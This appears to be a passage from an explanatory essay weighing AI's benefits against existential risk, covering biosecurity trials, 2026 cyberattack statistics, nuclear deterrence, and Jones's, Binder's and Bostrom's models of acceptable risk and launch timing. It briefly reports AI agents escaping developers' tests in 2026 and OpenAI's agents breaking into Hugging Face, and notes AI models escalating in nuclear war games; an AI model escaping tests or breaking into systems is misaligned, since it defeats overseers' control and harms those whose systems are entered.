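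AI could also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind makes the optimistic case in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026). He describes using AI on "root node" problems, which hold up many other kinds of research. One was predicting the shapes of proteins. Knowing a protein's shape can help a vaccine designer decide which part of a virus to imitate.

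Designing a vaccine is only the first step, however. Suppose design takes one month, trials take six, and manufacturing and distribution take another six. If AI cuts the design stage to a day, people get the vaccine after about 12 months instead of 13. That month could save many lives in a severe pandemic, but most of the wait remains. AI would save more time if it could also predict which vaccines will fail, so that nobody spends six months testing them.

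Testing may become the bottleneck in other sciences too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would also have to do laboratory work, not just read about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind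 and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Those with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, however. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show a task being done instead of only describing it.

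The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it has several limits. Experts had expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also had just four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

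Developers' later assessments are less reassuring. Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A company may treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, so these judgements do not measure what a beginner could do with it. Repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence.

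The need for testing slows defenders more than attackers. A vaccine has to be safe for billions of people, and factories have to make billions of doses. An attacker does not need a safety trial, and a contagious virus copies itself. If AI gave both sides good designs on the same day, the attacker could be ready much sooner. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it supports defensive acceleration's emphasis on filters and sensors, which people can install before anyone knows which virus is coming.

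### Cyberattacks in 2026

Security researchers number each newly disclosed software vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) in a public catalogue. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but according to the tracking site Zero Day Clock, the count has also risen because more organisations are allowed to issue the numbers.

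At first, the extra discoveries seemed to help defenders. The security firm VulnCheck examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the firm's researcher Patrick Garrity therefore thought AI was more likely to help defenders than attackers. In November, the French site Clubic reported that the share of all vulnerabilities exploited was still about 1.4%.

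But even if the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, the number rises with the total, from 700 out of 50,000 to 1,400 out of 100,000. Google, which counts far fewer cases, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the firm's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

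Google's researchers suspect that attackers mainly use AI to study published flaws and fixes, because this is easier than finding secret ones. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of hackers was exploiting it, and five more groups joined within a week. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a faster case in November. VulnCheck put decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, on the internet, and attackers were exploiting newly published flaws in it within a day. About 100,000 medical providers use the program, and a small clinic may take far longer than a day to install a fix.

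Finding flaws has also become much easier than fixing them. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its models to find and repair flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the project's public figures, which listed 37,966 findings by November. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

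The figure of 217 understates what the project has achieved. The German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model to repair their own software, and those repairs do not appear on Anthropic's list. But free, open-source software does have a backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 possible flaws because it had too few people to check them.

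Passing the findings on unchecked would only shift the work of checking them to software maintainers. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

AI can also write fixes for software vulnerabilities, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models often blocked some of an attacker's routes but left others open, and some of their repairs changed how the program worked. Six difficult cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. For now, skilled engineers, who are in short supply, still have to check the repairs.

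Attacks rose later than the number of known flaws. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that in late September attacks had not yet increased on a scale comparable to the record number of fixes. By 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers combined cheap AI models with software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. They exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, but did so faster and more persistently. The NCSC said that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the tools are easy to detect because they make so many attempts. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would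 increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed the latest fixes.

Japan's privacy regulator, the 個人情報保護委員会, counted 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to its *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily rate in October was about five times September's. However, when hackers break into a company that stores data for others, both that company and its clients may report the same incident. In November an attack on a single Japanese service affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The number of separate attacks may therefore have grown by much less than the number of reports. *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's figures do not show how many.

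Hackers seem to have gained from AI before the organisations they target did. Software makers released record numbers of fixes during the summer, which probably prevented some attacks, but breach reports in Japan rose without falling first. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, explained in September that attackers can use AI more freely because their AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and they lose little when an attempt fails. A defender's AI has to work on live systems, where a faulty fix can shut down the company, so someone has to approve each step, while an attacker's agents can keep working overnight without approval.

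Defenders may do better in the longer run. In October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which contain code that other programs use. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs, so it can miss the one that an attacker finds. A proof covers every input within its limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

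Proofs could remove one of the attacker's main advantages, which is needing only one flaw when the defender has to find them all. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these proofs cover only particular ways into the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. They also don't stop an attacker from using a forgotten key to get into a program that works as its designers intended.

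Attackers' tools are also improving. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. The proofs give good reason to expect that defenders could eventually catch up, but it is unclear when.

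### Nuclear war

No comparable real-world event has tested how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear powers deter one another by keeping some weapons safe enough to use after an enemy strikes first. Submarines are especially useful for this because they are hard to find. AI could make war less likely by strengthening this deterrence, or more likely by weakening it.

Optimists argue that AI could improve warning, verification and negotiation. An AI system might compare data from many sensors and recognise a false alarm before a leader acts on it. It might search satellite images for undeclared weapons sites, which would make it harder to cheat on a treaty. It might also help negotiators find terms that both sides prefer to a conflict. These ideas are plausible, but they rest on argument alone, and each has a difficulty. A confident but mistaken warning could cause the war it was meant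 to prevent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a technological arms race over visibility, in which governments can use AI to hide weapons programmes as well as to find them. Help with drafting terms will not lead a government to sign an agreement it does not want.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the main fears about how AI could make nuclear war more likely. Autonomous weapons might destroy an enemy's command systems or weapons very quickly, and AI might locate missiles and submarines so that a first strike could destroy them. A country that feared either would have to keep its weapons ready to launch at short notice and take ambiguous warnings seriously. A president with 20 minutes to decide can wait for a second radar to confirm an attack, but he may not wait if he believes the enemy could disable his missiles in five minutes. Nobody has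 been able to test these predictions or the hopeful ones.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why hidden weapons matter. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attack. Striking first pays only if the attacker would gain more than V, where

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

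Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If a first strike has a 10% chance of success, the attacker would have to gain more than 9,100 to make it worthwhile. If AI finds enough of the hidden weapons to raise that chance to 90%, the required gain falls to about 122. Real leaders do not decide on war this way, and many would find a nuclear attack abhorrent whatever the result of the calculation. One surviving submarine can also destroy many cities, so D is enormous and even a 10% chance of retaliation is a strong deterrent. The formula shows the direction of AI's effect but cannot predict its size.

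The same paper argues that a race to build AGI lacks the restraint of a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that holds back survives because its rival fears retaliation. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates everyone else and nobody can retaliate. Holding back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely either, since a rival may cause one anyway. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the winner takes everything. A country with nuclear weapons could still use them, or threaten to, before its rival's lead became decisive, which would create a different danger of war to stop the rival from winning.

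Most experiments on AI and nuclear decisions are games. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models including GPT-5.2 and Claude played against each other. They made 268 nuclear-level moves, and the opponent backed down after only 25% of them, more often escalating in return. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on both escalation and arms control. A model in a game does not risk losing a city, so these results are weak evidence of how a president would behave. They are a good reason not to let such models make nuclear decisions, and to be careful about asking their advice in a crisis.

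Governments can influence whether AI raises or lowers these risks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI very quickly without considering its effect on deterrence, and proposes nuclear arms control as a model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special AI chips could help a country prove that its AI projects do not threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents. Rivals would have to trust the chips, and inspectors would have to be sure that the country had no others.

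### What this means for total existential risk

Some people argue that advanced AI would lower total existential risk by protecting humanity from other dangers. A fall in the number of disasters would not be enough to show this, because most pandemics, and perhaps most nuclear wars, would be global catastrophes from which humanity could recover. If AI prevented half of all natural pandemics, it would save an enormous number of lives, but the chance of extinction might hardly change, because the virus most likely to kill everyone would probably be a designed one. If AI also made such a virus easier to design, the risk of extinction could rise even as pandemics became less frequent.

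The argument also depends on the AI being aligned. An AI system needs control over a hospital's network to protect it, and needs to know a great deal about viruses to design vaccines. A misaligned system with those powers would be more dangerous than an outside attacker, because it would not have to break in. AI agents escaped from their developers' tests several times in 2026, so alignment cannot be assumed.

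Even aligned AI does what its users want, so it matters who has it. The level of access that is best for one danger may be bad for another, though optimists often assume that people will share advanced AI widely. A tool that proves software correct should go to everyone, because every clinic needs protection, but a tool that designs viruses should not. The attackers in the NCSC's account relied partly on cheap models that anyone could download, which are also the models a small clinic could most easily afford. Keeping the best systems in one country would reduce misuse by criminals, but rival countries might then fear for their nuclear deterrents and act rashly.

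Advanced AI may eventually favour defenders in all three fields, and machine-checked proofs make this more plausible for software. But people would first have to survive the period in which attackers had the new abilities and many defenders had not caught up. That period began for computer networks in 2026. The damage so far has mostly been stolen data and disrupted services, which people can recover from. They might not recover if attackers gained a similar head start with engineered biological viruses.

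## How much risk of extinction the benefits could justify

Suppose the optimists are right that advanced AI would make people much richer and healthier, and the pessimists are right that it might kill everyone. Whoever decides whether to go ahead must then judge how large a chance of extinction the benefits are worth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to calculate this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He uses simple models, mainly to find out which assumptions the answer depends on, and does not claim to have found the right number.

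### When to switch AI off

In the first model, a society runs AI for as many years as it chooses and then switches it off for good. Each year of AI raises everyone's consumption, meaning what they can spend on goods and services, at a rate g, but also carries a chance δ that AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If people survive, their consumption stays at the higher level forever.

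To compare richer lives with lost lives, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, here called v. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 on standard estimates, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Running AI for one more year adds g to consumption in every later year, but it also creates a chance δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v. The society should continue while δ × v is smaller than g, and stop when

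v = g / δ

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Then g/δ is 10, so people should keep AI running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so they should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

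The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Going from $80,000 a year to $160,000 therefore improves her life as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000 if γ is 1, but only half as much if γ is 2.

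When γ is 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Consumption must then grow 55-fold for v to reach 10, which is roughly the gap between the poorest countries and the United States today. This takes 40 years at 10% growth, and a yearly risk of 1% over that time adds up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. This takes 4.5 years at the same growth rate, and the same yearly risk adds up to a 4% chance of extinction.

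The 40-year answer is also very sensitive to the risk. If the yearly risk is 1.5% instead of 1%, the same formula gives less than seven years.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, the only choice is between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time chance that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

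| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Some people expect AI to cause a singularity, in which growth becomes so fast that consumption is effectively infinite. If γ is 1 or less, a singularity would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. Economists mostly use higher values, which put an upper limit on well-being. With γ at 2, the average American's well-being is 6 on Jones's scale, where death is 0, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. She should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in return for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would take her part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk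 to about 7%.

Longer lives do not run into this limit. In the model, future well-being loses 2% of its weight each year, 1% through discounting (after allowing for births) and 1% through deaths, so one unit of well-being a year is worth 50 units in total (1/0.02). If AI halves the death rate, the yearly loss falls to 1.5% and the total rises to about 67. A 25% chance of extinction brings the expected total back to 50. Longer lives would therefore justify a risk of up to 25% even if nobody became richer.

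So if γ is 2 or more, forecasts about medicine matter far more than forecasts about growth. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan, which is the improvement Jones assumes. Bostrom's case for moving quickly also depends on expected years of life.

But the calculation should count only the years of life that people would not get otherwise. Suppose ordinary research and narrow tools such as AlphaFold would also halve the death rate, but 20 years later than general AI would. By the same arithmetic, the risk that longer lives alone could justify falls from 25% to about 8%. Someone who thinks narrow tools can deliver most of the cures should therefore accept much less risk from general AI than Jones's figures suggest.

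### What to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much is worth spending to make it less dangerous. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) as people limited their activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

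American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger comes in the next 10 to 20 years, it could be worth spending 5–10% of income every year to prevent it, provided the spending works.

Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones has to guess. In his main example, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

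Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or the spending reduced it too little. All these figures include only the benefits to people alive today.

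The comparison with Covid is imperfect. As Jones says, the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People in 2020 also knew they could avoid infection by staying at home, whereas nobody has such a reliable way to make a superintelligence safe. The simulations are therefore a good reason to look for effective safety measures, but they do not show that any particular programme is worth its cost.

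One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Dave Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *Safety Spending at Scale* roughly estimates worldwide spending on AI safety at $0.7–1.25 billion a year, depending on what one counts. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it is far below $310 billion. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so Jones's 1% for safety would exceed even that. The American government's contracts and grants for AI of every kind totalled only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024.

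There are too few safety researchers to make good use of $310 billion next year. But the 4% in the Covid comparison was mostly output that people gave up, not government spending. By the same reckoning, if a rule slowed AI and made the economy 1% smaller than it would have been, that loss would count as spending on safety. Jones's argument can therefore support strict regulation as well as research grants, if the regulation reduces the risk enough.

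### What experts say the risk is

Both of Jones's calculations need an estimate of the risk, and the best-known estimates come from surveys. The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in one of six leading AI journals and conferences. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that worried researchers were especially keen to take part.

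The survey randomly assigned people differently worded questions. One group of 1,321 gave the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, the figure that Bengio cites. A second group of 661 gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Because the two groups answered such similar questions so differently, the researchers probably did not have precise estimates in mind.

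The survey's respondents also disagree with one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the first group's answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a few very high answers pull the average up to 16.2%. The average is more useful for Jones's purpose, because a government that thought each respondent equally likely to be right should use it as its own estimate. With γ at 2, a 16% risk is far too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if it also halves the death rate. A 5% risk would be close to the highest acceptable level for AI that brought only growth. The survey probably overstates the risk Jones has in mind, which is that everyone dies, because its question also covered futures that leave people alive but powerless.

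Grace and colleagues caution that these researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They may also know little about the arguments over safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had limited exposure to the main safety concepts. It also reports the extremes of expert opinion on the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts at 99% and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun considers effectively zero.

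People with more practice at forecasting gave lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of making accurate predictions. They deliberated in four stages from June to October, according to an account by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers hoped that discussion and prize money would bring the groups' estimates closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge.

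How much governments should spend depends heavily on which group is right. Spread evenly over the period, the superforecasters' figure is about 0.05% a decade and the AI experts' is about 0.4%. Jones calculates that if only people now alive count, even 0.1% would justify no spending on his main assumptions. The AI experts' figure would justify some. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction.

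A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, though most of them would fall short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The survey closed in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the same experts might answer differently now.

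In Jones's formula, g and δ have to describe the same scenario. Combining the growth from rapid progress with the danger from slow progress would make AI look much safer than the experts think it is. Jones expects the largest benefits and the largest dangers to go together.

AI systems are not a useful check on these estimates. Kauk put the first group's question to 241 language models. Most answered close to 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published opinions. Someone who asks several chatbots may wrongly conclude that people agree on the answer.

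### Growth without AI

Jones's first model assumes that nobody gets richer without AI. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) instead lets consumption grow by 2% a year when AI is off. With γ just above 1, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, people should never switch it on. The case for AI is weaker because AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve anyway. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI brings growth of 30% a year.

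Houlden also considers a six-month pause before people switch AI on. He assumes that AI would bring 30% growth and that safety research during the pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the risk falls to 0.9% or the planner discounts the future very little. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. People with a higher γ would run AI for only a few years, so they would gain less from making each year safer. Houlden later found an error in his separate calculation of the best length for a pause, and the corrected version favours pausing in more cases.

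### Future generations

In Jones's second model, concern for future generations rules out almost any risk of extinction only if AI does not lengthen lives. In that case, as the discount on the future falls to zero, the acceptable risk also falls to zero, even in return for infinite consumption, because people would be risking an unlimited future for a limited gain.

If AI halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises above 90% when the discount is very low, partly because longer lives mean a larger population. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI extends their lifespan from 100 years to 200. The population doubles, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction. People who care about humanity's survival for other reasons, such as its culture or its unfinished projects, need not accept this.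 Jones notes that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than certain death for 10% of the population, although his models treat the two as equal.

The high figures also depend on assuming that the only choice is between building AI now and never building it. If a safer AI could give people the same longer lives 50 years later, they would miss 50 years of benefits out of an extremely long future by waiting. That is a small loss compared with a 50% chance of losing everything. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower, but his model does not include that option.

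Counting future generations has a more predictable effect on spending. When Jones adds as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, the best amount to spend in his main example rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

### Rich, poor and the planner

Jones's models have one planner who chooses for everyone, but people with different incomes would make different choices. Suppose γ is 2, AI brings 10% growth and the yearly risk is 2%. The average American should then refuse AI. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of her own consumption, so she should want to run AI for about five years, with a 10% chance of extinction over that time. If the yearly risk is 1%, the average American should run AI for 4.5 years, but someone who consumes twice as much should refuse it. Because they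 all face the same danger, any decision will go against what at least one of them would choose.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's view that poorer countries may therefore be more willing to take the risk. They would gain only if the growth reached them, which the models assume by giving everyone the same increase. The formula also cannot show how much risk very poor people would accept. With γ at 2, it implies that life is no better than death for someone who consumes a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, yet billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living.

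In practice, a few companies make many of the decisions that Jones gives to the planner. He suggests that the entrepreneurs who run them may tolerate more risk than the average person. If their γ is 1 and everyone else's is 2, they would want to run AI for 40 years, while most people would want to stop after 4.5. Even a planner who balanced everyone's interests perfectly would not have the consent that Häggström demands.

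Competition could lead to too much risk even if every company were cautious. Jones describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. If five companies each added half a percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction, the total would be 2.5%, which is too high under Jones's formula to justify any of them continuing, even with 10% growth. But a company that expects the other four to carry on will consider only its own half a point, which is low enough under the formula to justify going ahead.

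## Whether waiting makes advanced AI safer

Jones's main models leave out the option of building the same AI later, when it might be safer. Waiting lowers the transition risk if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safe. In the meantime, background risk accumulates, and people keep dying of disease and old age. The best time to launch a superintelligence therefore depends on how fast AI safety improves, how dangerous the world is without superintelligence, and whose deaths count.

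### Binder's rule

Binder assumes that a safe superintelligence would end every other threat to humanity and that an unsafe one would kill everyone. Humanity therefore has to survive until it launches a superintelligence, and that superintelligence has to be safe. Let p be the chance that it is safe and δ the annual background extinction rate. Waiting another year lowers humanity's chance of reaching the launch by a proportion δ but raises p. Humanity should wait as long as p's annual percentage growth exceeds δ, and launch when the two are equal.

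Suppose launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. After one year the risk is 9%, so the chance of survival rises from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of about 1.1%. Waiting is worthwhile because this gain is well above Binder's illustrative background rate of 0.1%. After about 22 years the risk is down to 1%, and humanity should launch, because another year of research would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, which no longer exceeds the background rate.

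How long to wait depends heavily on the background risk. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction would launch advanced AI once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. If safety research stopped making progress, waiting would have no benefit, and even a very dangerous launch would be better than none, because a constant background risk, however small, eventually kills everyone.

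### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Binder's rule does not count deaths from old age or disease during the wait, because humanity survives them. Bostrom starts from those deaths and asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest expected lives. He counts only these people and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left. He then supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

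(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The calculation also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only half of humanity did, the average gain would still be large enough to put the threshold at about 94%, but the other half would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

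Both thresholds compare launching now with never launching. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
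| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For a starting risk of 50%, the longest delay in the table comes from moderate progress in reducing that risk. A person with 40 years left to live has a 50% chance of seeing a successful launch if it happens now. She has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, so waiting has to raise the chance of success by enough to make up for that. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, a launch next year has a 50.5% chance of success, but she has only a 97.5% chance of being alive for it. Her overall chance falls to about 49%, so she should not wait. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, her chance rises to about 54% after one year and keeps rising for years. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, her chance reaches about 93% after one year and 95% after two, then starts to fall because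 little risk remains to remove.

Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as Binder's, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the time to launch under Binder's rule is when the risk is about 1%, compared with about 19% under Bostrom's. The gap comes almost entirely from the background danger, which is 2.5% a year in Bostrom's rule and 0.1% in Binder's.

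Under the same formula, and with the same progress in safety, an older person with eight years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below about 54%, while a younger person with 60 years left should wait until it is below about 13%. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch.

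### Discounting and better lives

Most of the benefit in these calculations lies centuries away, and many people care less about the distant future. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years at full value, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. If the alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch then falls from 97% to about 44%. The best delay also grows, for example from zero to 29 years with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year.

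But if life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the 29-year delay would disappear again. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less the more they already have, as most people probably do. For them, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 13 months, and the risk at launch would still be nearly 18%.

Progress in medicine could make waiting much safer. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely this is, and in most of his tables he assumes that it will not happen. People who expect narrow AI tools to produce many of these medical advances should therefore favour longer delays than the optimal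 ones in those tables.

### Moving fast and then pausing

So far, AI safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after researchers have built AGI but before anyone deploys it widely. Until AGI is built, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they do not know which methods AGI will use. Once it is built, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research.

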